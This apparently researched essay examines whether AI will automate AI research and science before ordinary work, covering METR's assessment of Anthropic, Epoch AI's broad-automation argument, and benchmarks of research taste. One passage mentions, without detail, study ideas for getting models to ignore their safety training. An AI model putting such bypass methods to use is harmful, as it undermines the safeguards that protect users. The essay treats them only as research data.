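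METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is fairly close to Anthropic's earlier estimates, though the two aren't quite comparable because AI was already helping a little during METR's baseline period.

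There are reasons to doubt the doubling. The benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks, on which automatic training works best, so the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

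The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff in Anthropic's informal Slack polls estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR regarded this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. It also said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

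This evidence shows that AI is taking over a growing part of AI research, but it is weaker evidence that AI research is ahead of other work, since nobody applied the same measures to chemists or accountants. The gains inside Anthropic also extend beyond research. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's lawyers are processing more contracts and its accounts department more invoices. It also reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic has dropped from 27 percent to 9 percent. Toner and colleagues had suggested watching for something like this, because a company that replaces junior engineers while still hiring scientists probably expects to automate only the engineering soon.

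### Code written and research done

The main objection to all these forecasts is that writing code is not the same as doing research. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, examined how much research such a figure could represent. Suppose every finding needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and researchers used to spend a share *c* of their time on code. If code became free, they could spend all their time on the rest, and their output would rise to at most

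1 / (1 − *c*)

times its old level. Because each finding needs the same amount of code as before, code output could rise by no more than that either. With half their time on code, the limit is double. An eightfold increase would require them to have spent at least seven eighths of their time on code, which is hard to believe of people who also plan experiments, read results and attend meetings. More likely, they now write more code for each finding. They may be testing many more ideas because testing has become cheap, without finding nearly as many more good ones. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

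Anthropic shows signs of this kind of bottleneck. Human code review has started to delay the rest of the work, and employees have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Business Today reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human instructions or approval. Setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

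Anthropic replies that AI research depends less on brilliant ideas than the objection assumes. Inventions as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it argues, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who only choose research directions can each oversee far more work than before.

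METR's findings partly support this reply. If AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast, the extra code is not all waste. But by Amdahl's law, if AI did its share of the work instantly, a speed-up of 1.8 would mean that the rest used to take about 55 percent of the time (1/1.8). People, and the chips they wait for, would then still determine the pace of more than half the work, even with Claude writing 80 percent of the code.

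Anthropic's reply is therefore a better argument for fast AI research than for fully automated AI research. A company whose few remaining scientists each direct thousands of agents might progress extremely quickly, but it would still need the scientists. Anthropic thinks AI may eventually acquire research taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes. If so, AI companies could plausibly automate their own research first, since they have the data and the motive to train AI for it. If taste proves much harder to train than coding, their researchers could keep their jobs longer than many people whose work doesn't require it.

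## The view that ordinary work is automated before science

A scientist's job might outlast most others even if machines acquired research taste easily, because it also includes a lot of ordinary work. Erdil and Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, argued this in 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Researchers operate instruments and software, interpret images, coordinate with colleagues and keep long projects on course. Erdil and Barnett think a machine that could do all this could also do most other jobs, and that machines will have taken over many of the more routine ones by then. They therefore expect AI to automate "a large share of the general workforce" before it fully takes over research.

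If research needs every ability that an ordinary job needs, machines can't learn research before they learn the job. They can learn the job first only if research also needs something more. Erdil and Barnett think it needs more agency, meaning competence at carrying out a plan and adapting it when circumstances change.

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast from March 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts and discussed a puzzle that shows what they thought AI models lacked. A model has to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, and it pays a dollar for each command. It knows that if a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. The reasoning models of the time opened files at random anyway. Those models are long out of date, but the example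 helps explain why rapid progress in mathematics didn't persuade Erdil that AI would soon do most jobs.

### Counting the tasks

O\*NET, the American catalogue of jobs, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists and scores each for importance. In Epoch AI's essay, Erdil and Barnett label each task by whether it needs only abstract reasoning, which covers purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, including coding and writing reports. They judge that six tasks do: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health departments and advising doctors. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, they judge that only standardising dosages needs abstract reasoning alone.

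That last figure makes the job look more hands-on than the whole list does. The six tasks make up 40 percent of the job when weighted by their importance scores, only slightly less than the 43 percent they make up when all tasks count equally. The labels are also open to dispute. Planning and directing studies, investigating the causes of diseases and studying physiological processes are all labeled "no", although a senior scientist can do much of that work at a desk. Changing those three labels would bring the total to nine out of 14. The task with the highest importance score is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials, which is necessary for safety but doesn't itself produce discoveries.

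Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, a language model, sort the tasks of twelve research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex use of a computer, and those that need someone to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical manipulation and advanced agency. They published their conversation with the model, so others can check how it sorted the tasks. But the sorting can only reflect what O\*NET's one-line task descriptions mention, and these are often vague. Other research on automation has the same weakness. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most relied heavily on O\*NET.

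A larger problem is that ordinary jobs contain physical tasks too. For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Barnett had an earlier model, GPT-4o, label every task in O\*NET. He found that people could do only 34 percent of the tasks remotely, and that the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. Medical scientists seem, if anything, less tied to a physical place than the average worker, since 43 percent of their tasks need only abstract reasoning. The comparison is rough, because different judges labeled the tasks using different tests. Such counts also depend heavily on the question asked. Dingel and Neiman, two economists who used O\*NET to study working from home during the pandemic, concluded that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home.

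The argument is therefore much more convincing for office work than for nursing or construction. Erdil made a narrower claim in a later interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, where he doubted that anyone could automate AI research without also automating much of the rest of the economy, "at least the remote parts".

The forecast also compares all of research with only a large share of other work, so it could come true even if research were no harder to automate. Suppose machines took over all jobs, including the twelve research occupations, in random order. On average, the last research occupation would be automated after 12/13 of other jobs (about 92 percent), and the first after only 1/13 (about 8 percent). Ordinary work would then come first by Erdil and Barnett's standard. To show that research is harder to automate, they would need evidence that a typical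 research job comes late, not just the last one.

### What AI companies have reason to build

The rest of the case is economic. AI companies choose which abilities to train, and they have more reason to train the ones customers will pay for, so demand can affect which work is automated first.

American workers' output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. According to official estimates cited in Epoch AI's essay, research by private firms contributed only 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett raise the figure to 0.4, or about 20 percent of the growth, to include publicly funded research. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

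They also estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Adding 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of adding 1 percent more research. They concede that the data may understate the value of research. But they calculate that even if research caused all the growth that more labour and equipment can't explain, its effect would be only half that of labour.

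Much of the value of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. Erdil told the Future of Life Institute that an AI company would keep some of the benefit of its own software research and lose some to competitors, but would keep almost none of the benefit of basic research in biology. For the same reason, Barnett doubted that Anthropic would devote most of its computing power to biology, however much society would gain. Erdil and Barnett advise AI companies to build agents that can browse the internet and operate commercial software rather than models that assist biologists.

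This is a good reason to expect companies to neglect biology, but not AI research, which improves their own products. The total wage bill may also be the wrong measure, because while chips are scarce, a company earns most by using them to replace the workers paid the most per hour. When the interviewer asked whether AI companies would therefore automate machine-learning research first, Erdil answered "Initially, yes", if AI was equally capable of every job. He estimated that a human brain does about as much computation as one H100, a powerful AI chip, and that the world had perhaps ten million of those.

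*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a published response to the essay, also predicts that high salaries will attract automation to AI research. It adds that intelligence matters more in research than in most jobs, so a model that reasons very well but handles everyday tasks badly might be worth far more as a researcher than as an office worker. These are reasonable arguments for trying to automate AI research first, but other work could still be automated sooner. The pressure from scarce chips may also ease. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the data centres and chips now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

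AI could earn most of its money from ordinary work even if it learned to do science first. On the forum LessWrong, Barnett explained to readers of Epoch AI's essay that his thesis was that automating research alone would add much less to output than automating labour broadly.

### Whether a machine has to do the whole job

Employers designed research jobs for people, but a laboratory using AI could divide the work differently. If technicians handled the tissue samples, as they might for Amodei's virtual biologist, the AI would not need to do most of the physical tasks on the medical scientists' list.

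Dividing the work between an AI and technicians brings automated science closer without doing the same for retail. Erdil and Barnett could reply that an AI could also tell a shop's staff what to order and where to put it, but the shop would still need its staff, whereas the laboratory would have replaced its researchers. They could more convincingly reply that technicians can't supply agency or coherence. The AI would still have to remember why the team abandoned an approach six months ago and notice when a new result makes it worth trying again.

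How much the missing abilities matter depends on more than the number of tasks that need them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models AI's effect on a field of research as depending on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Erdil and Barnett's counts estimate only the first of these.

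A machine might also skip some of what human researchers do, such as applying for grants, but history gives reason to doubt that such shortcuts would be enough. Epoch AI's essay points out that software libraries and laboratory equipment have automated parts of research for decades without causing an explosion of progress, which suggests that the remaining parts limit the pace. One reader on LessWrong objected that many of the remaining bottlenecks are human limitations: people can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and a scientist takes 28 years to grow up and train. If so, the history is weak evidence of how fast research would go without people. But the objection gives no reason to think that machines will soon be able to do the remaining parts. Shortcuts are available in ordinary work too. A cash machine replaced part of a bank clerk's job without being able to do the rest.

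Erdil's own view of which abilities are hard to automate creates another problem for the argument. He thinks that if nearly everyone is about equally good at something, evolution has probably refined that ability, which makes it hard to reproduce in a machine. People vary enormously at chess, and computers needed roughly 100,000 times more effective computing power to get from club level to world-champion level. Skill at handling objects varies much less, and Barnett suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a good test of whether AI had caught up. If the abilities people share about equally are the hardest to automate, the jobs that consist mostly of them should be automated late.

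Erdil and Barnett can answer that scientists need those abilities too. But if the same missing abilities are delaying the automation of both kinds of work, science might be automated very soon after ordinary jobs. There would be a long gap between the two only if research needed *much* more agency or coherence than other jobs do. That is plausible for a ten-year drug programme, but less so for a short computational study, which may need less long-term planning than managing a restaurant.

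### What firms had automated by late 2026

Soon after writing the essay, Erdil and Barnett founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu, which gave them a commercial interest in the subject. They believe the company can eventually automate most white-collar jobs, according to The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025). Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies train their models. Its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, but it started with software engineering, which is well paid and relatively easy to check.

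Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, extended the essay's argument to programmers. They predicted that software engineering might be both one of the first white-collar jobs to be automated and one of the last. They expected AI to write most code soon, but pointed out that programmers still have jobs even though compilers write nearly all machine code. Software companies would need people with engineering expertise until AI could do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. By then, they thought, AI would probably have taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs.

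The part about code has held up well. Mechanize tells applicants that its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents, because people now write code too slowly. But AI can't yet fully automate AI research, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* and an October 2026 assessment by Epoch AI.

However, AI hasn't taken over a large share of ordinary jobs either. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that evidence from software engineering, where few regulations stand in the way, was enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of capability. Layoffs are an imperfect test, because firms can be slow to use what machines can already do. But AI was also unreliable at everyday computer work. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher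 asked an AI agent to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It transferred only part of the article to one site and mangled the footnotes. He gave AI a 50 percent chance of managing the whole task by mid-2028. This supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that research jobs are full of ordinary work that AI can't yet do, but it also suggests that AI isn't about to take over ordinary office jobs.

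So far, automation has gone furthest in programming, including the programming that AI research requires, which fits somewhat better with the view that AI research is automated first. Erdil and Barnett's prediction could still come true, because AI companies still need their researchers. Erdil and Barnett expected widespread automation to take years or decades, and in March 2025 Erdil thought it would be about 30 years before AI could do any remote job. But if Cotra is right that AI companies could do without their technical staff within several years, ordinary work would come first only if machines took over ordinary jobs far faster than they have so far.

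## The view that research judgment is the last ability machines acquire

Some people expect research taste to be among the last abilities machines acquire. A machine that lacked it could run a laboratory for years and find nothing worth knowing, even if it had all the agency that Erdil and Barnett consider necessary.

A researcher uses taste whenever she must make a decision before she can know the right answer. Suppose a chemist wants a better battery material. She has already chosen this problem over others she could have spent the next five years on. She then chooses which of a hundred compounds to make first. After six have failed, she has to decide whether to make a seventh or abandon that family of compounds. Then one sample conducts electricity twice as well as expected. This could be a discovery or the result of a contaminated beaker, and finding out will take a month.

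A researcher will learn within days whether she picked a good compound, but perhaps not for years whether she picked a good problem. A machine could therefore learn to pick compounds long before it learns to pick problems.

### Few examples and no agreed answers

Research judgment is hard to learn because each scientist chooses few problems and, unlike bug fixes, those choices can't be scored automatically. A scientist who starts two projects a year for thirty years learns how sixty choices turned out. Journals contain millions more examples, but they mostly publish successes, so a model trained on them would learn from few failed ideas.

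Expert ratings may not be able to stand in for the missing scores, because experts can disagree about which research is better. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers who study quantum algorithms to choose between research proposals, 15 pairs each. Their preferences differed sharply, and some made opposite choices when each proposal was better by a different criterion, such as novelty or how widely the result would apply. Fan and colleagues' software could adapt to each researcher's taste from these few comparisons, so imitating one person may be fairly easy, but it is harder to decide whom a machine should imitate. Disagreement also benefits a field because its researchers then pursue different approaches, whereas a thousand copies of a model with a single taste would all pursue the same one.

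Three economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect human judgment to remain integral to science for these sorts of reasons. They define judgment broadly. It includes weighing goals that conflict, guessing what causes what, and noticing that one problem resembles another. They divide research into four stages and write the productivity of science as

ω = α × β × γ × δ,

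where α is how productive a team is at generating questions, β at generating ideas that might answer them, γ at designing experiments and δ at testing. AI helps most where it has a great deal of data to learn from. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is their main example, and they place it in the design stage. Where data are sparse, they think people keep their advantage.

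Because the four terms multiply, a machine that designs superb experiments but can't generate a worthwhile question produces almost nothing by itself. Opponents of this view can also use the formula to argue that a machine only a tenth as good as people at generating questions could make up for it by being ten times as good at testing.

Agrawal and colleagues assume, but do not claim to have shown, that judgment will remain hard for AI over a horizon of about ten years. They accept that AI may eventually acquire it. They also assume that a true AGI must have judgment equivalent to a person's. By that standard, a machine without research judgment isn't AGI, so judgment can come after AGI only if AGI is defined by a lower standard, such as matching a typical adult.

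### Taste as an ordinary skill

People who train young researchers often describe taste less mysteriously. They say beginners have poor instincts because they have seen few projects succeed or fail, and that their instincts improve as they see more. A good supervisor speeds this up. The student guesses what the supervisor will say about an experiment, hears the answer, and works out what she missed. Students learn to design single experiments fairly quickly, because the results come back in hours or days, but they learn to choose projects much more slowly.

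Machines would have some advantages in learning research judgment. A thousand copies of a model could each work on a different project and pool what they learned. Within a year, the model would have seen more outcomes than any scientist sees in a lifetime. Experts could also correct its choices as they correct a student's. But the thousand projects would need funding, and extra copies wouldn't shorten a ten-year clinical study.

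Taste also transfers poorly from one field to another, and in a fast-moving field it goes out of date. A model with excellent taste in AI research might have to develop it again for immunology. If so, machines will acquire taste one field at a time, beginning with those where experiments are quick and inexpensive. That would be at least as consistent with AI research being automated first as with judgment coming last.

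### Predicting which idea will work

AI benchmarks provide some of the fastest feedback in science, and models have learned to predict the results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas that researchers had already tested against each other, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked language models which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks.

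GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 52 percent right. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a program that looked up related papers, it got 77 percent right on pairs that each included an idea published after its general training data ended. Wen and colleagues found that its accuracy did not depend much on whether the newer idea had won. They checked this because researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to an old one, so the model could have been picking whichever idea looked newer.

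They also gave 45 pairs to human experts, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the trained system on 29 (64.4 percent), a difference that could easily be luck. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgment, far less than anyone would spend before committing months to a project, but they had published on these topics and still did no better than chance.

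The experts also didn't agree with each other much. Each expert matched the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent for five people flipping coins.

A year later, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result from a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and their trained model picked the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. The main test is less convincing than the earlier one because it did not separate old ideas from new, so the model could have seen in its training which methods became standard. However, they report that the skill carried over to more recent results outside language processing.

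These models learned a skill that experienced researchers want and mostly lack. But in each case somebody had already chosen the goal and the benchmark, and both ideas had been good enough for someone to try. The models' task was like choosing the chemist's next compound, which is a different judgment from deciding whether she should be working on batteries.

### Citations as a substitute for importance

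Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried something close to Karnofsky's idea of training an AI judge on citations. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high long-term impact, measured by expected citations. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Training on these pairs raised a model's accuracy at picking the more cited paper from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, and the model did just as well on papers published after its training pairs. GPT-5.4 got 81.6 percent with no special training.

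Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to train another model to propose follow-up ideas. The second model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared them all with one another, and training rewarded the ideas that won most often. Other models preferred the ideas it wrote after training to those it had written before. Nobody carried the ideas out, so this shows only that a model can learn to write proposals that other models rate highly.

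The judge may mostly have learned what researchers like to cite. In one example, it picked a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data because algorithms stay relevant for longer. A scientist might well reason the same way, but that reasoning is about what readers will find relevant and gives little evidence of whether either method works.

A smaller experiment from 2025 used the speed of citation instead, and the models did much worse. It took 38 papers about teaching language models to reason and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared short descriptions of the papers in pairs, and none of them came close to reproducing the ranking. Longer descriptions hardly helped. The task was harder than the one Tong and colleagues set, because the papers were all on one subject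 and the descriptions left out the results. Tong and colleagues used pairs with large gaps in citations, and their models read the abstracts, which usually include the results.

Citation speed is a weak measure of taste. A paper can gain citations quickly because its authors are famous, it comes with convenient software, or its subject is fashionable. An idea as slow to catch on as CRISPR would score badly. The experiment also included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it couldn't test whether a model would avoid projects that come to nothing, and avoiding them may be the most valuable use of taste.

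### Agreeing with experienced researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to predict which AI safety research proposals experts would prefer. Much of the work in this field has no benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5.

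At first the scores were almost useless as a standard. When one researcher preferred a proposal, a second agreed only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues improved this in several steps:

1. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question separately and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.
2. They split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each person revised their own scores.
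3. Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences of researchers who reported strong confidence after the discussion.
4. They compared these preferences with the scores of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion and so could not have been talked round.

Agreement rose to 68 percent when researchers felt sure of their judgments after discussion. It was 59 percent when they felt sure before discussion, and 49 percent after discussion across all confidence levels. Confidence apparently means more once someone has pointed out what you missed. Baig and colleagues had a language model classify the disagreements. About 17 percent came from one person misreading the proposal and 9 percent from not knowing about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about what would work, and 21 percent from weighing importance, novelty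 and practicality differently. These are differences of taste, which can persist however long the researchers talk.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required the confident researcher to have scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree 77 percent of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. A stricter count of only the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals gives 83 percent. Both figures describe the clearest cases. On ordinary pairs, colleagues predicted a researcher's preference only slightly better than chance.

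Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 percent. Kimi K3 scored 59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models of the time at long practical tasks, scored 51 and 48.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be wrong by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The test therefore can't rank the models or establish that even the best has any taste. If all 19 models tested had guessed at random and independently, the luckiest would have scored about 60 percent. Fable 5 scored 48 percent when it reasoned briefly and 60 percent when it reasoned at length, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

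There is better evidence that people outscore models, but not for how large the gap is. Four proposals appear ten times each, so one odd opinion about any of them counts repeatedly. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62 percent and people about 70, a difference of about four pairs.

Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where human agreement was 76 percent, but only 31 percent on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The instructions told the models, like the human raters, not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs. This looks like a habit that training could correct, and they think future models could close the gap with people. However, hiding the question also lowered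 Fable 5's score on the other 74 pairs from 69 to 61 percent.

More fundamentally, the researchers may be wrong. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them. The experts who predicted benchmark results no better than chance had less time and a different task, but their failure is a reason not to treat expert preference as the truth.

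### From idea to finished work

Ratings of research ideas can mislead because an idea may look better on paper than it turns out to be. Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited natural language processing researchers to write ideas, and had others rate them alongside AI-written ones without knowing which were which. The AI ideas scored higher. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds and had the finished projects rated. Ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which erased the AI ideas' advantage.

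Baig and colleagues tried something similar on a very small scale in December 2025. They generated 40 safety proposals with AI, chose the two they liked best, and entered them in a real selection round without telling the selectors that AI had written them. Nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. Ranking in the middle is impressive, but people had used their own judgment to choose the two proposals from the original 40.

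The most thorough practical test of research taste is in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no model could have seen the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

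The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' mistakes are more informative than their scores. The agents began well, with hypotheses much like those the original researchers had started from, but abandoned them after small tests that could not have shown whether they were right. The agent studying personalities had planned to explore for about 42 hours and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, decided to argue that no good method existed. One reviewer called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

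The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, whose comments matched many of the authors' criticisms. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to try something fundamentally different. Both finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent.

These are failures at three of the chemist's decisions: what to try next, when to give up and how to respond when something goes wrong. The agents never faced her first decision, which question to study, because people had given them one.

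Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from these results. They studied two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The project's core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. However, a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same way on one of the questions, although it spent its money too quickly instead of too slowly. Anthropic limits Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether a stronger model would do better.

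The AI reviewers' success suggests a way to improve the agents. If models recognise bad research more reliably than they avoid producing it, developers could use their reviews to score the agents' research taste, which otherwise has no score. But the reviewers saw only bad papers, and they might have rejected good ones too.

### Buying taste with more attempts

Cheap attempts can make up for a low success rate, as long as they don't share a flaw and somebody can recognise success. They can do so more efficiently with the help of a mediocre judge. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a judge shown a working idea and a failing one picks the working one with some fixed accuracy. The laboratory generates several ideas, runs a knockout tournament and tests only the winner. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the winner works this often:

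| Judge's accuracy | Best of 2 ideas | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (guessing) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60 percent | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| 77 percent | 15% | 22% | 31% |

If a judge that is right 77 percent of the time picks from eight ideas at a time, the laboratory needs about three experiments for each success instead of ten. A language model can generate ideas with very little effort, so the judge could pick from far more than eight. A machine doesn't need an expert's instincts if it can tolerate about two failed experiments for each success.

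The calculation makes the machine look better than the evidence supports, for two reasons. The 77 percent comes from tests on published methods with a known benchmark, and no one has shown such accuracy on raw ideas of every quality. A judge with a blind spot would also make the same mistake in every round, so a longer tournament would help less than the calculation implies.

How much this helps depends on what each failure costs. Three failed experiments on a small model may cost less than an hour of a researcher's pay, while three failed training runs on the largest models, or three failed drug trials, could ruin a company. Repetition also does little to fix the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw. Their agents gave up too early in every run, and a thousand more agents with the same tendency would probably have done the same.

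Trial and error also needs a goal. A search through a million battery materials can replace a chemist's instinct for compounds, because a meter can measure how well each one conducts. But she can't learn from those measurements whether batteries were the wrong problem to work on.

### A lasting barrier or a delay

Taste hasn't improved automatically with other abilities. On the TASTE test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56 percent, while the far more capable Opus 5 scored 51 percent in July 2026. These scores are too imprecise to show a decline, but they would probably have shown the large improvement that would be expected if taste came with better reasoning and coding.

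Yet few developers seem to have trained models specifically for research taste, and where researchers have tried, the models improved quickly. Training on only 6,000 examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from chance to 77 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can't learn to judge experiments. For decisions whose results come back within days or weeks, the evidence favours a delay over a permanent barrier, and AI research involves many such decisions. If Anthropic is right that AI research seldom depends on brilliant ideas, that kind of judgment may be enough for much of the field.

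There is much less evidence about whether machines can choose good problems. None of these experiments tested whether a machine can pick a problem that later proves important, and a proper test would take years. Some of the expected difficulties, such as slow feedback and a lack of records of failure, would apply to any learner, however intelligent. They are a good reason to expect this ability later than the rest, but they don't prove that there is a permanent barrier, since people manage despite them.

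Legg expects a delay of a few years between minimal and full AGI. Even a delay that short would leave human scientists choosing the problems after minimal AGI had arrived.

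## Whether automating all of science requires general intelligence

If science requires the abilities that make people generally intelligent, a machine that could replace every scientist could replace most other people too, and the view that science will be automated well before AI reaches general human level would be wrong. The dispute is about whether science is "AI-complete", the term AI researchers use for a problem whose solution would be enough to solve every other problem in their field.

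### What AI-complete means

The idea comes from computer science, where a *reduction* is a quick way of turning one problem into another. For example, a university that wants to schedule exams so that no student has two at once can draw a dot for each exam and a line between any two exams that share a student. It then colours the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour, and assigns each colour a time slot. Any program that can colour dots this way can therefore schedule exams.

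NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that thousands of seemingly unrelated problems from physics, biology, industry and elsewhere turned out to be equivalent in this way.

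Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". In his 1987 doctoral thesis on programs that daydream, Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem. The usual example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) explains, the judge can pose any AI problem as a question, so a machine that always passed would have to be able to solve them all.

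Nobody can prove that a problem is AI-complete the way mathematicians can prove that one is NP-complete, because tasks such as understanding a story have no exact definition. The claim that science is AI-complete therefore rests on informal arguments, two of which are worth taking seriously.

### Science studies everything

Science includes the study of human behaviour. Psychologists study humour, economists study bargaining, and linguists study how people take hints. If a machine lacks a human ability, some scientist probably studies that ability, so the gap could limit the machine's research. For example, a machine that missed sarcasm would misread interviews and might never think to ask why people are sarcastic.

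One objection to the claim that automating all of science requires general intelligence is that scientists don't need every ability they study. Ornithologists, for example, can study flight without being able to fly. A similar point came up in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a post arguing that the AI 2027 forecast is too fast. Its author asked whether an AI would have to be superb at creative writing before it could improve the writing of future models. A commenter called Ryan answered that human AI researchers don't have to be superb writers.

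Scientists can also rely on the abilities of the people they study. A linguist who speaks no Turkish can ask native speakers which sentences sound wrong. An automated linguist could do the same, because automated science can still use human subjects. This helps less when a researcher has to understand people before she knows what to ask them. An anthropologist at a ceremony must work out whether the participants are solemn or joking, and a historian must notice when the writer of a letter is flattering the king.

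Science is so broad that a machine would probably need very wide abilities to do all of it, but this breadth is little evidence that it would need them to do chemistry alone. It is also little evidence that the machine would need physical skills, since a researcher can study nursing without being able to lift a patient.

### Building whatever is missing

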